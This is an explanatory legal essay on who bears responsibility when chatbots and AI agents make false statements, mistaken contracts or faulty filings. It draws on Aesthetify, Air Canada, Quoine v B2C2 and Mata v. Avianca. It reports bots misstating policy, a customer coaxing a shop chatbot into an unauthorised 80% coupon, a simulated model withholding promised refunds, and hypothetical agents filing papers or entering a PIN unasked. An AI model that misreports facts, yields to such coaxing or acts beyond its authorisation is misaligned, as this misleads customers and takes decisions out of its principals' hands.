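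A German case suggests that warnings may protect companies less elsewhere. Aesthetify, which offers beauty treatments, had a chatbot on its website. In April 2025 a user asked it whether the company's two managing directors, who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered that they were and offered an appointment, although neither had completed specialist training. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued and won in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm on 12 May 2026, and it has published the judgment.

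Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its training material contained no false statements about the two doctors. The court still treated the answers as the company's own conduct, because Aesthetify had put the chatbot into operation and could control it. The judges noted, as proof of control, that the company had easily reprogrammed the chatbot after the complaint.

The company also argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and would check its answers. The judges replied that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if it had expected customers to distrust it. The second point is a good one, because a company that invites customers to ask its chatbot instead of its staff can't easily claim that only a careless customer would believe the reply.

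DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Hamm and Air Canada decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. This seems right for chatbots that talk about the company's own services, but the Hamm case concerned misleading advertising, so no customer had to show a loss. The Hamm judgment was also not final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

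Another German ruling seems to conflict more directly with the Hangzhou ruling, because it concerned a provider that answers questions about anything. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* reports that a Munich court temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers in its AI-generated search summaries, which the court regarded as Google's own words. But those publishers objected to what Google told other people about them. The Hangzhou court separated claims for purely financial loss, like Liang's, from claims over personal rights, and it might have been stricter about the latter.

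The facts of the two cases therefore explain well enough why the Canadian and Chinese rulings went opposite ways. The remaining disagreement is about how far a company can protect itself by warning customers that its chatbot may be wrong.

The two cases suggest that commitments are hard to identify from a chatbot's messages alone. The Hangzhou message looked more like a promise, with a sum of money and a condition attached, but it obliged nobody to pay. Air Canada had to pay because of a polite instruction about a refund form. A filter that searched for phrases such as "I will compensate you" would have caught the first message and missed the second. To catch the second, it would have needed to compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's real policy.

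### An 80% discount

No court appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on a discount invented by a shop's chatbot, but one dispute shows what the two sides would argue about. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a February 2026 Reddit post about a small British business. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and raise it to 80%, and the chatbot generated a coupon code. The checkout system rejected the code, but the customer typed it in the comments and paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order, refunded the deposit and explained that the code was invalid.

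Hinojosa thinks businesses should generally be bound by what their chatbots promise, through apparent authority, because they present the chatbot as their official customer service and customers can't see its limits. She also objects to letting a standard disclaimer remove that protection. Her proposal draws on the Air Canada case but goes further than the tribunal did. Apparent authority could let a customer claim the discount itself, whereas the British customer would probably get nothing under misrepresentation because the owner had returned the deposit.

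Her argument is persuasive for a customer who asks an ordinary question and gets a plausible answer, but weak for this customer, as Hinojosa partly concedes. Someone who has to argue for an hour to get 80% off, and then sees the system refuse the code, has good reason to suspect that the shop never agreed. The Hamm judges left open the similar issue of whether a company is responsible for statements that a user provokes with slanted questions, because the questions to Aesthetify's chatbot had been neutral.

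The discount story is also thinly sourced. It comes from an anonymous post, so it is more useful as an example of the legal problem than as evidence that such cases are common.

### The support bot that invented a rule

A chatbot can also tell customers that they have fewer rights than they do. In April 2025 users of Cursor, a programming assistant made by the startup Anysphere, found that the software logged them out when they switched between computers. When they wrote to customer support, an AI called "Sam" replied that this was expected under a new login policy, but there was no such policy (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). eWeek quotes the bot's claim that Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

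Developers spread the news on Reddit and the forum Hacker News, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Anysphere's founders, wrote that customers could use several machines. He apologised and said the company was investigating whether a recent security change had caused the logouts. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* adds that Anysphere refunded the developer who raised the issue and began labelling AI replies in its support email.

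No court was involved, and probably none needed to be. A support email about a non-existent policy is unlikely to change a customer's contract, so Truell's correction was enough to confirm what subscribers could do. But it couldn't bring back customers who had already left because they thought they would need a second subscription for their laptop. Like Moffatt, they had acted on a false policy, but here the company bore much of the loss.

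The bot's human name made the mistake worse, because a customer who knows that a bot wrote an email might ask a person to confirm it, or at least wait a day before cancelling. The new labels are therefore useful, but they don't make the answers more accurate. A company that relied on them too heavily would come close to making Aesthetify's argument that customers should have known better.

### Correcting a promise before and after reliance

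When a company discovers that its chatbot has made a mistaken promise, the most useful thing it can do is tell the customer quickly and plainly. This usually solves the problem if the customer hasn't acted yet, because an offer that nobody has accepted can normally be withdrawn, and a customer who knows the truth can't reasonably rely on the earlier mistake.

Air Canada could have avoided the claim by sending Moffatt a message correcting the error on 11 November, before the first booking. A message on 14 November would have come too late for the flight to Toronto, but Moffatt could still have asked for the reduced fare before buying the ticket home, which accounted for about half of the loss. By February, when the airline admitted the error, both flights were over and only compensation could make up the loss.

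The chatbot linked to the right policy in the same message as its wrong answer, but the link did not serve as a correction because Moffatt was not told that the two conflicted. Speaking to an employee didn't help either, because that conversation was apparently about the size of the discount, not when to apply.

The China Consumers Association has recorded complaints about unreliable information from AI customer service, according to CCPIT's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026). Internet Info Agency's *China's First National Standard for Human-AI Customer Service Collaboration Takes Effect* (2026) describes requirements for a clearly visible route to human staff, in force from 1 September. This should make it easier for customers to dispute a bad answer, but it will do less for customers like Moffatt, who have no reason to doubt the answer until the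 company refuses to pay.

Once a customer has relied on a chatbot's promise, the company has to deal with what the customer has spent or given up. It can keep the promise, as the company head who honoured his software's misquoted prices did, or it can pay for the loss. Keeping the promise is often cheaper when the sum is small. Moffatt claimed $880, and Air Canada spent months on emails and a tribunal case before it had to pay $812.02. The tribunal didn't deduct the $200 goodwill coupon the airline had offered, because there was no evidence that Moffatt had accepted it.

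But paying every such claim would be a mistake. If the British shop had honoured the 80% discount, other customers would have had a reason to spend an hour arguing with its chatbot. Refunding the deposit was the better choice because it left the customer no worse off than before. A promised refund must also reach the customer, unlike those that Opus 4.6 withheld in the vending simulation.

The company should then correct the chatbot, although this mainly helps later customers. In Germany, the correction may not end the dispute. Aesthetify switched its chatbot off as soon as it received the complaint, added an instruction and a keyword filter, and admitted the error. But it refused to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the statements recurred. Under German law, courts normally require such an undertaking before they accept that the risk of repetition is gone. The court therefore banned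 the false descriptions, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

Manatt's *AI Gone Wild* advises companies to have formal procedures for conflicts between automated answers and official policy. These procedures should include searching old conversations, because a chatbot that gives one customer a wrong answer has probably given it to others. The logs will show who received the answer, but not who bought a ticket or cancelled a subscription because of it. The company would therefore have to write to everyone who received it, including people who never noticed the mistake and might now ask for a refund.

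## A mistaken trade between two programs, and the legal ways out of a contract

No court reviewed the British shop owner's decision to cancel the order with the 80% discount. In April 2017 a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore cancelled 13 completed trades for a similar reason, that the price was absurd, and one of the traders sued and won. The programs on both sides followed fixed rules, and the judges knew of no earlier case in which anyone had pleaded mistake over a contract made this way.

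### How one ether came to cost ten bitcoin

The facts come from the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran an exchange where customers traded bitcoin, ether and other cryptocurrencies with one another. Quoine was also the exchange's main market maker, a trader that constantly posts offers to buy and sell so that others can find someone to trade with. Its Quoter Program posted these offers based on prices from other exchanges. Quoine's chief technical officer estimated that the company made about 98% of the market-making trades.

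B2C2, an English company, was a smaller market maker on the same exchange. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost all of its trading software, which calculated B2C2's prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange's list. The software couldn't run without a price, so Boonen gave it a fallback selling price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the list was empty. He had earlier set the fallback at 50, and before that at "a very high number". The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

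The exchange failed in stages:

1. On 13 April Quoine changed the passwords for several systems but forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program, which lost its access to outside prices and stopped posting offers for ether and bitcoin. Nobody received an error message, because that notification was switched off.
2. Over the next six days, customers used up the existing offers and the list grew thin.
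3. On 19 April the exchange's software checked the accounts of two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, who had borrowed ether from Quoine. It estimated what they would have to pay to buy the ether back at the prices on the list. The cheap offers had gone, so the estimate shot up and the software treated both customers as unable to repay.
4. It then automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. Once the cheaper offers ran out, the best price was B2C2's fallback.

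The 13 trades were made at 10 or 9.99999 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092.5 bitcoin for 309.25 ether, normally worth about 12.4 bitcoin. A bitcoin cost roughly $1,200 at the time, so B2C2 got about $3.7 million for ether worth $15,000. Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the software sold some 3,000 on its behalf because Quoine had never built in a check that customers could cover such trades.

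Boonen saw the trades the next morning. At 6.15 he emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and moved the coins back.

### Why the reversal was a breach

Quoine kept the accounts, so reversing the trades was technically easy. But under its terms with customers, an order was "irreversible" once filled. The judges held that this bound Quoine as well as its customers. They also held that the trades were contracts between B2C2 and the two borrowers, so Quoine had reversed contracts to which it was not a party.

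Quoine pointed to a risk statement, posted on its website four weeks earlier, that said it might cancel a trade made at an "aberrant value". The court held that the statement had never become part of the contract, because Quoine had uploaded it without alerting customers to any change in the terms. In any case, the statement covered prices that the exchange's system had got wrong, whereas B2C2's software had quoted exactly the price Boonen gave it.

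Quoine also asked the court to read an unwritten term into the contract that would let Quoine reverse trades made at abnormal prices after a technical fault. Singapore courts add such terms only where the parties left a gap, and there was no gap here because the contract included a promise that trades were irreversible.

A clear rule that customers had accepted would probably have protected Quoine. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, American stock exchanges used their rules on "clearly erroneous" trades to cancel trades at prices that differed by at least 60% from those just before the crash.

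### What the programmer knew

Quoine's main defence was that the trades were not valid contracts. As the objective test implies, a person who knows that the other side has made a mistake about the terms can't enforce those terms. Lawyers call this unilateral mistake. In 2005 the same court had applied the rule to buyers who ordered large numbers of laser printers that a website had priced at S$66 instead of S$3,854. The buyers had known about the error, so they had no contract.

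Singapore law has two versions of the rule. Under the common law, the other side must have actually known of the mistake or deliberately ignored signs of it, and the contract is then void, as if it never existed. Under equity, a more flexible body of rules, it can be enough that a reasonable person would have known of the mistake, provided the other side also acted unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, meaning it stands until the mistaken party has it set aside. Equity can protect an innocent third party who has bought the coins in the meantime.

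The mistake must also be about a term of the contract. In Smith v Hughes, an English case of 1871, a racehorse trainer bought oats that turned out to be new, though he had wanted old ones. Such a buyer has to keep the oats even if the seller knew he mistook them for old ones, unless the seller also knew he thought the contract promised old oats. Pulsar had assumed that the exchange would work properly or would stop trading if it didn't. The majority rejected the common-law defence because it considered this a mistake about the circumstances, not about a term. The orders were to buy at the best available price, and the software had done so.

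The majority then considered whether B2C2 had known of any mistake. The trades took place around midnight with no human watching, and the programs could not know anything. But both programs were deterministic, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input. The judges reasoned that such a program only does what its programmer set it to do, so a court should examine the programmer's state of mind.

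The test was therefore whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his price of 10 bitcoin, and whether he had set it to take advantage of that. His knowledge was relevant from the writing of the code until the trades, so it would have counted if he had learned of Quoine's fault on 18 April and left the software running to profit from it.

B2C2 passed this test. The trial judge had accepted that Boonen chose the fallback mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in strange market conditions, and that he never thought about forced purchases by borrowers. His email showed only what he realised after the trades. Four of the five judges therefore upheld the contracts. The trial judge had refused to order delivery of the bitcoin after their price rose steeply, but B2C2 could claim damages.

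### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, agreed that nobody had made a mistake about a term of the contracts. He would still have let Quoine undo the trades under the rules of equity, because any human trader who saw them would have known that something had gone badly wrong.

Mance's main objection was that the majority's test is almost impossible to meet. Boonen would have had to foresee this particular accident, or believe that nobody could ever pay his price except by mistake. Under that test, a programmer can keep any windfall if he can imagine one genuine market, however bizarre, in which someone would pay the price. When two people make a deal, courts consider market conditions that day. Mance saw no reason to ignore those conditions just because the parties had used computers, which he called "outworkers, not overlords".

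He proposed asking whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have thought the trades were anything but the result of a serious error. Courts already use a hypothetical person in contract law when they judge people's words by what a reasonable person would understand. The test also required little guesswork here. Boonen's company was connected to 15 exchanges, so he could see that nothing extraordinary had happened to the price of ether, and he had blamed a breakdown at Quoine as soon as he looked.

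Mance also dealt with the arguments against relief:

- Quoine was careless. So are many people who make mistakes, he replied, and the same thing could have happened without carelessness if a mouse had eaten through a cable.
- The parties could have agreed on a rule for such cases. That is equally true of most disputes over mistake or misrepresentation, and the law helps people anyway.
- Other traders may have relied on the deal. A court can refuse relief in equity if it would harm them. B2C2's software had already resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine exchanges, but nobody argued that this should prevent the cancellation.
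- B2C2 had done nothing wrong when it made the trades. In Mance's view, it was unconscionable to keep a benefit that it had immediately recognised as the product of an error.

The majority replied that these traders had chosen a system in which nobody would review a deal before it closed, and that a court shouldn't add "another last look" that they could have bargained for but didn't. This argument is serious in a market where firms resell within seconds and need to know that the first trade will stand. But a trader who receives 250 times the market price can hardly have planned around it, so Mance's rule would do little harm to honest traders in a case like this one. The rule would be harder to apply to a price that was wrong by 20%.

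### From fixed rules to language models

The majority limited its test to deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for an AI that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own".

Whether a person chose the program's answers in advance is a better dividing line than determinism. Engineers can make a language model give nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time, even though nobody chose those answers beforehand. Boonen chose the price of 10 bitcoin for an ether and could explain it in court. If an AI agent set that price, there might be no person whose reasons a judge could examine.

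Suppose a supplier's website mistakenly lists a €400 chair at €4, and an office's AI agent orders 200. The "programmer" might be the company that trained the model, the company that built the purchasing agent, or the office manager who wrote its instructions. The majority referred to the person running the algorithm, which suggests they meant the manager. The test works well if she wrote "look for pricing errors and order before the shop corrects them". If she wrote only "buy chairs at the best price", no human had the supplier's mistake in mind, and the office could apparently hold the supplier to selling 200 chairs for €800.

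That result looks worse if the agent's log contains the words "probably a pricing error, so order now". A human buyer who wrote this would lose the chairs. A court could reach the same outcome by treating the office as knowing what its agent had noted, a method that DeMott finds useful and Mik distrusts. Or it could ask, as Mance does, whether a reasonable buyer would have seen the mistake. A reasonable buyer would see that a 99% discount on an ordinary chair is a mistake, and the court wouldn't need a theory of what a language model knows. Mance's approach therefore suits AI agents much better, and it resembles the UNCITRAL provision on unexpected actions.

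The majority's reasoning may be more favorable to a principal whose own AI agent made the mistake. Quoine lost partly because both programs had worked as their designers intended. If an office asks its agent for 100 chairs and the agent orders 1,000, the agent has not worked as intended. Because quantity is a term of the contract, the office could show a mistake about a term, but it would still have to show that the supplier knew or should have known of the mistake. No court appears to have decided such a case yet.

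### A hotel room in the wrong month

Mistake is only one way out of a contract, and often not the easiest. In March, a woman asks her AI agent to book a hotel in Denver for three nights from 12 June, for a conference. The agent instead books three nights from 12 July, at a non-refundable price of $540. The hotel's website confirms the booking within seconds, and she reads the confirmation the next morning.

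| Exit | Who may use it | Until when | Cost | The hotel room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking an offer | Whoever made the offer | Until the other side accepts | Usually nothing | Too late |
| Denying authority | The principal | Until she approves the deal, in words or by conduct | Proving the limits she set, perhaps in court | Unlikely to work |
| Mistake | The mistaken party | Promptly after discovering it | Returning any benefit, and often a lawsuit | Only if the hotel had reason to notice |
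| UETA section 10(2) | An individual who erred when dealing with the other side's program | Promptly after learning of the error, and before benefiting | Returning or destroying what she received | Not for her agent's error |
| EU right of withdrawal | A consumer who bought from a business at a distance | Normally 14 days | Often the return postage | Not for a hotel stay, even in Europe |
| Negotiated release | Either side, if the other agrees | At any time | Whatever the other side asks | Her best chance |

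An offer emailed to a human supplier may stay open for hours, so a principal who spots a mistake can still phone to withdraw it, though the withdrawal takes effect only once it reaches the supplier. Some offers are harder to revoke. An American merchant who promises in a signed document to keep an offer open can be held to that promise for up to three months, and German law makes offers binding for a reasonable time unless the person making the offer states otherwise. On a booking website, the customer usually makes the offer and the company accepts it with the confirmation, which leaves no time to intervene.

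The woman could also say that she authorised a booking in June, not July. But the hotel saw only an ordinary customer with a valid card, and under the tool view it is not bound by her private instruction. If she reads the confirmation and does nothing for a month, the hotel can also argue that her silence ratified the booking.

### Whose error does UETA section 10 forgive?

Section 10 of UETA deals with changes and errors in messages between the parties. Its first paragraph applies if the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. For example, an office and its supplier might agree to confirm by phone any order above 100 chairs. If the office follows the procedure and the supplier doesn't, the office can get out of an erroneous order that the supplier would have caught by following it. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explains in its comments that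 this rule covers errors by machines as well as people.

The second paragraph needs no prior agreement, but it protects only individuals. A person can escape the effect of her own mistake "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" if that program gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. Typically, a customer types 1,000 instead of 10 on a shop's website that has no review page. To avoid being bound, she must promptly tell the shop about the error and that she didn't intend to be bound, follow its reasonable instructions for returning or destroying the goods, and not have benefited from them. The West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error* follows the model text, and the Maine Legislature's *Effect of change or error* likewise prevents businesses from excluding this protection by contract.

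Some commentators think the second paragraph also helps people whose own AI agents make mistakes. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, begin with a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They write that customers can reverse a transaction if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* makes much the same claim. If they are right, the woman can cancel her room, because her agent never showed her the dates.

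The statute's text doesn't support this. It requires that the individual made the error and that the program was another person's electronic agent, but the woman asked for June and the program was acting for her. The drafters' comment also states explicitly that the paragraph covers only human error. It calls a mistake by the electronic agent a "system error" and leaves it to the first paragraph or the general law of mistake.

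Treating the company that runs the AI agent as "another person" makes sense only when the hotel itself supplies the booking assistant. Otherwise, the woman would have to notify that company and return what it had given her, but her reservation came from the hotel. Even when the hotel supplies the assistant, the customer must have made the error, for instance by typing the wrong month.

The case is harder if the woman types "July" by mistake and her own agent books July on the hotel's website. The error is hers, and since UETA treats her agent's acts as her own, she arguably made it while dealing with the hotel's program. The hotel would answer that its website displayed the dates before payment. The drafters recommend such a confirmation screen for businesses that want to prevent these errors from undoing a sale. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether a screen that only her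 agent processed gave her an opportunity to correct the mistake.

Proskauer is more careful and says only that section 10 "may be relevant" to misunderstood prompts and hallucinations. The comments don't bind judges, so a court could still read the paragraph more broadly. But an AI company that relies on the broad reading may give its customers false hope, and a customer who relies on it may wait until the hotel is no longer willing to help.

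### What the hotel had reason to know

The woman could fall back on the general law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood summarise the American rule, set out in section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. She would have to show that the mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the contract, that it materially harmed her and that she did not bear the risk of it. She would also have to show either that the hotel knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

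Losing $540 is unpleasant but probably not unconscionable, and a booking for July looks normal to a hotel. Stern and Greenwood also ask whether AI agents are now so well known for disobeying instructions that people accept the risk by using one, which would weaken her case further.

In their example of a trip to the wrong Paris, an agent books a hotel in France for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas, and leaves the hotel a note that mentions the Texas conference. Such a note might help. If the Denver agent had written "guest is attending the June conference" in the comments box, the hotel would have had a reason to notice the error. But if only software processed the booking, a judge would face the same problem as in the Singapore case, because a receptionist would have spotted the contradiction but none saw the booking. Mance's approach would release the woman from the contract,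 whereas under the majority's, the judge would ask what the designers of the booking system had in mind, and they surely did not have this situation in mind.

### The European right to change one's mind

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer who buys online from a business can withdraw within 14 days without having to show a mistake or give any other reason. The period usually starts with delivery for goods and with the conclusion of the contract for services. It is extended by up to a year if the business fails to tell the customer about the right. The business must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, but the customer commonly pays to return the goods. Since June 2026, websites that sell to consumers have had to provide a withdrawal function where the right applies.

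This way out should apply whether the consumer or an AI agent placed the order, so it is the most useful one for an agent's unwanted purchases of ordinary goods. A European who asked for one kettle and received four could return three of them, or all four, without having to argue about whether the agent had authority to buy them.

The exceptions cover much of what people want AI agents to book. Customers have no right to withdraw from a contract for goods made to their specifications, food that spoils quickly, or digital content once the download has begun with their agreement. The right also does not cover most passenger transport. The directive excludes hotel stays, car hire and event tickets for specific dates too, because the business has set aside a room, car or seat that it may struggle to resell. The woman would therefore have no right to withdraw even if her hotel were in Lisbon.

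Buyers in the United States have no general right to withdraw from online purchases, but local rules sometimes help. California requires hotels in the state to allow free cancellation for 24 hours after confirmation if the guest books at least 72 hours before check-in. Under that rule, the woman could have cancelled the next morning if her hotel had been in Los Angeles.

### Asking to be let go

In Denver she has to ask the hotel to release her. It can agree at any time, and in March it has little reason to refuse, since it has four months to sell the July room to someone else. She is more likely to succeed if she asks to move the booking to June than if she demands a refund, because the hotel keeps the sale. She may have to pay the difference if June is more expensive, and she should get the new dates in writing. The same request on 10 July would probably fail, because the hotel would already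 have turned other guests away.

Disputing the charge with her card company would repeat Quoine's error. She might get her money back temporarily, but the contract would still exist and the hotel could still claim the $540. She should also stop her agent from trying to fix the mistake by itself, because if it books a June room elsewhere before the hotel replies, she may owe money for two rooms.

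## Court filings, sworn forms and missed deadlines

A court or tax office has less freedom to undo a filing than the hotel in Denver, which can release its guest with a one-line email, because fixed rules determine what effect a submitted document has and when it is too late to change it.

Suppose a company has lost a lawsuit, and its AI agent has drafted a notice of appeal. While the draft is in the company's shared folder, anyone there can correct or delete it. Once the agent uploads it to the court's filing system, the company has appealed. The lawyer named at the bottom now vouches for the document, the company has met its 30-day deadline, and the other side can hold the company to the wording. If the notice covers only the damages, for example, the company may have given up its challenge to the rest of the judgment.

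Other filings start a legal time limit. Once an American files a tax return, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) normally has three years to claim more tax for that year. Statements in a filing can also be hard to take back. If a company admits a fact in its written answer to a lawsuit, the court usually treats that fact as settled unless the judge lets the company amend the answer. A log of the agent's tool calls would show each of these filings as an upload, and the web address might be the only sign that a document was filed with a court rather than saved as a draft.

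### What a signature on a court paper certifies

In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer in the case to sign every paper in their own name, or the party to sign personally if they have no lawyer (Counsel Stack, *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*). In *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, Richmond (2025) calls signing a significant act and observes that lawyers often do it without thinking about what it means.

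Under Rule 11(b), anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies the following, to the best of their knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry:

- Purpose: they are not filing it to harass someone, cause delay or run up costs.
- Law: existing law supports the legal arguments, or there is a serious argument for changing it.
- Facts: evidence supports the factual claims, or probably will after further investigation.
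- Denials: the evidence supports any denial of the other side's claims, or the denial is reasonably based on a lack of information.

In Business Guides v. Chromatic (1991), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the Supreme Court that even a client who signs a paper alongside a lawyer must meet an objective standard of reasonable inquiry. Sincere belief in what the paper says is not enough. The case concerned an earlier version of Rule 11, but its reasoning weakens a good-faith defense for anyone who signs what an AI agent has written without checking it.

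An AI agent can't sign a court paper, since it is neither a lawyer nor a party, but it may be able to file one. Under a federal rule, a filing counts as a person's signature if it is made through their account with their authorisation and has their name in the signature block. A lawyer who tells an agent to file a brief this way has therefore signed it, even if she never opened the final version.

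If the agent files a draft on its own initiative, the lawyer can argue that she didn't authorise it. But without her authorisation the brief would be unsigned, and the court must strike an unsigned paper unless she promptly signs it. She would have to choose between vouching for a draft she hasn't checked and having no brief on file, possibly after the deadline has passed.

No reported decision appears to deal with a court paper that an AI agent filed by itself. The closest example is the Stockholm café's application to the police for outdoor seating. In the court cases so far, people have filed what software wrote, and the best known is Mata v. Avianca.

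### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, researched the response with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the response under penalty of perjury and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases.

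These facts come from the judge, Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for help. His main concern was that the lawyers passed up several chances to correct the error:

- On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it.
- On 11 and 12 April, Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. LoDuca got more time by claiming to be on vacation, although it was Schwartz who was away.
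- On 25 April, LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with excerpts from the invented decisions attached. Schwartz had already searched for one of them, "Varghese", and failed to find it.
- On 25 May, three weeks after Castel had raised the possibility of sanctions, Schwartz finally admitted that ChatGPT had supplied the cases.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real, and it answered that the case "does indeed exist". An AI agent that checks its citations by asking the model that produced them could fail in the same way.

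Under Rule 11(c)(2), an opponent who wants sanctions must send the filer the motion 21 days before filing it with the court, and the filer can withdraw or correct the challenged paper during that time. If Avianca had sent such a motion on 15 March, LoDuca could have avoided sanctions under it by withdrawing his response by 5 April. Withdrawing a filing is easier than getting out of most contracts, because the filer doesn't need the other side's consent. But Mata would then have had no response on file to the airline's motion to dismiss, unless the judge granted more time.

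Avianca never used this procedure. Castel raised the matter himself, so the 21-day period did not apply, but he could impose sanctions only if he found bad faith. LoDuca's signing of the first document without any inquiry was enough to show it. Castel also relied on what both lawyers did afterwards, including LoDuca's lie about the vacation and Schwartz's misleading account of his research. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the truth in March or April. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who leaves a false statement uncorrected in a pending motion is still advocating it.

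Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. He dismissed Mata's claim the same day because it was filed too late.

The case is also unusual in who is bound. When a human assistant makes an authorised contract, the principal owes the money and the assistant normally owes nothing. Under Rule 11, by contrast, the person who signs a filing is personally answerable for it, even though it is made for a client. A lawyer who uses an AI agent to write briefs therefore risks her own money and reputation.

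A lawyer's conduct after the error can affect the sanction. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer in Fletcher v. Experian to pay $2,500 over a brief with quotations that AI had invented. The judges said they would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming.

### More than 2,000 cases

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, usually fake citations. It leaves out mere allegations, with a few exceptions. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that writes about legal risk, reports the latest count as 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States. The earlier counts below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) and the blog post *Database of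 AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The database grew much faster in early 2026 than in late 2025, but the pace then held steady at about five cases a day. A bad filing is counted only if someone notices the error, a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. The true number must therefore be higher, and the steady pace doesn't establish that lawyers have become more careful.

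Better research tools help only partly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research that found legal research systems still gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up documents before answering. It also mentions a 2026 change to one state's court rules, under which filings must include verification that the legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This adds little to what Rule 11 already requires in federal court, but it makes it harder for a lawyer to claim she didn't know she had to check.

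### What a person has to declare

Some forms require more than a reasonable inquiry. A taxpayer who signs a US income tax return declares "under penalties of perjury" that she has examined it and that, to the best of her knowledge and belief, it is true, correct and complete. An AI agent can collect her bank records, calculate the tax and fill in every box, but she must still examine the return herself because the declaration is about what she has done and believes.

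Even a human representative can sign someone else's tax return only in limited circumstances, such as illness or a long absence abroad. Paid preparers sign a separate declaration, and the taxpayer still has to sign her own. When she files electronically, she signs with a PIN. An AI agent with access to her tax software and last year's return could probably enter that PIN for her. The return would look normally signed to the IRS, and federal law would presume that she had signed it until she showed otherwise.

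Suppose the agent adds a $3,000 charitable donation to her tax return that she never made. If the donation cuts her tax by 22% of that amount, she has underpaid by $660, and a penalty for negligence could add 20% of the underpayment, or $132, plus interest. If she didn't know about the donation, she probably hasn't committed a crime, since the offence requires a wilful falsehood. But if she signed without looking, she knowingly made a false declaration that she had examined the return.

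A taxpayer can usually correct a tax return. A second return filed before the deadline normally replaces the first, and after the deadline they can file an amended one. The original remains on record, however. In Badaracco v. Commissioner (1984), the Supreme Court held that an honest amended return did not restore the usual three-year limit after a fraudulent original, so the IRS could still claim the tax at any time.

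The US Patent and Trademark Office requires signers to enter their own electronic signatures, for example by typing their name between two slashes. A secretary may prepare the whole form but may not type the signature for the signer. In April 2024, the office published guidance applying this rule to AI tools, which can't sign filings or hold accounts in its filing systems. Under the guidance, a person who simply trusts a tool's accuracy has not made a reasonable inquiry.

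| Document | What an AI agent can prepare | What a person must do | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal court brief | Research, draft, list of citations | Sign after a reasonable inquiry into law and facts | Withdraw or correct it, ideally before anyone complains |
| US tax return | Records, calculations, completed form | Examine it and declare under penalties of perjury that it is true | File a replacement or an amended return |
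| Patent or trademark filing | Draft application, drawings, replies to the office | Enter their own signature after a reasonable inquiry | Amend it within limits; an improper signature may cost the applicant the filing |

Software can easily type a name between two slashes, so this rule relies on honesty and on penalties afterwards. Applicants who trusted the wrong helper can face severe penalties. In 2021 the office ended more than 15,000 trademark applications linked to a company in Shenzhen, partly because of false signatures.

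### Two-Way Media v. AT&T

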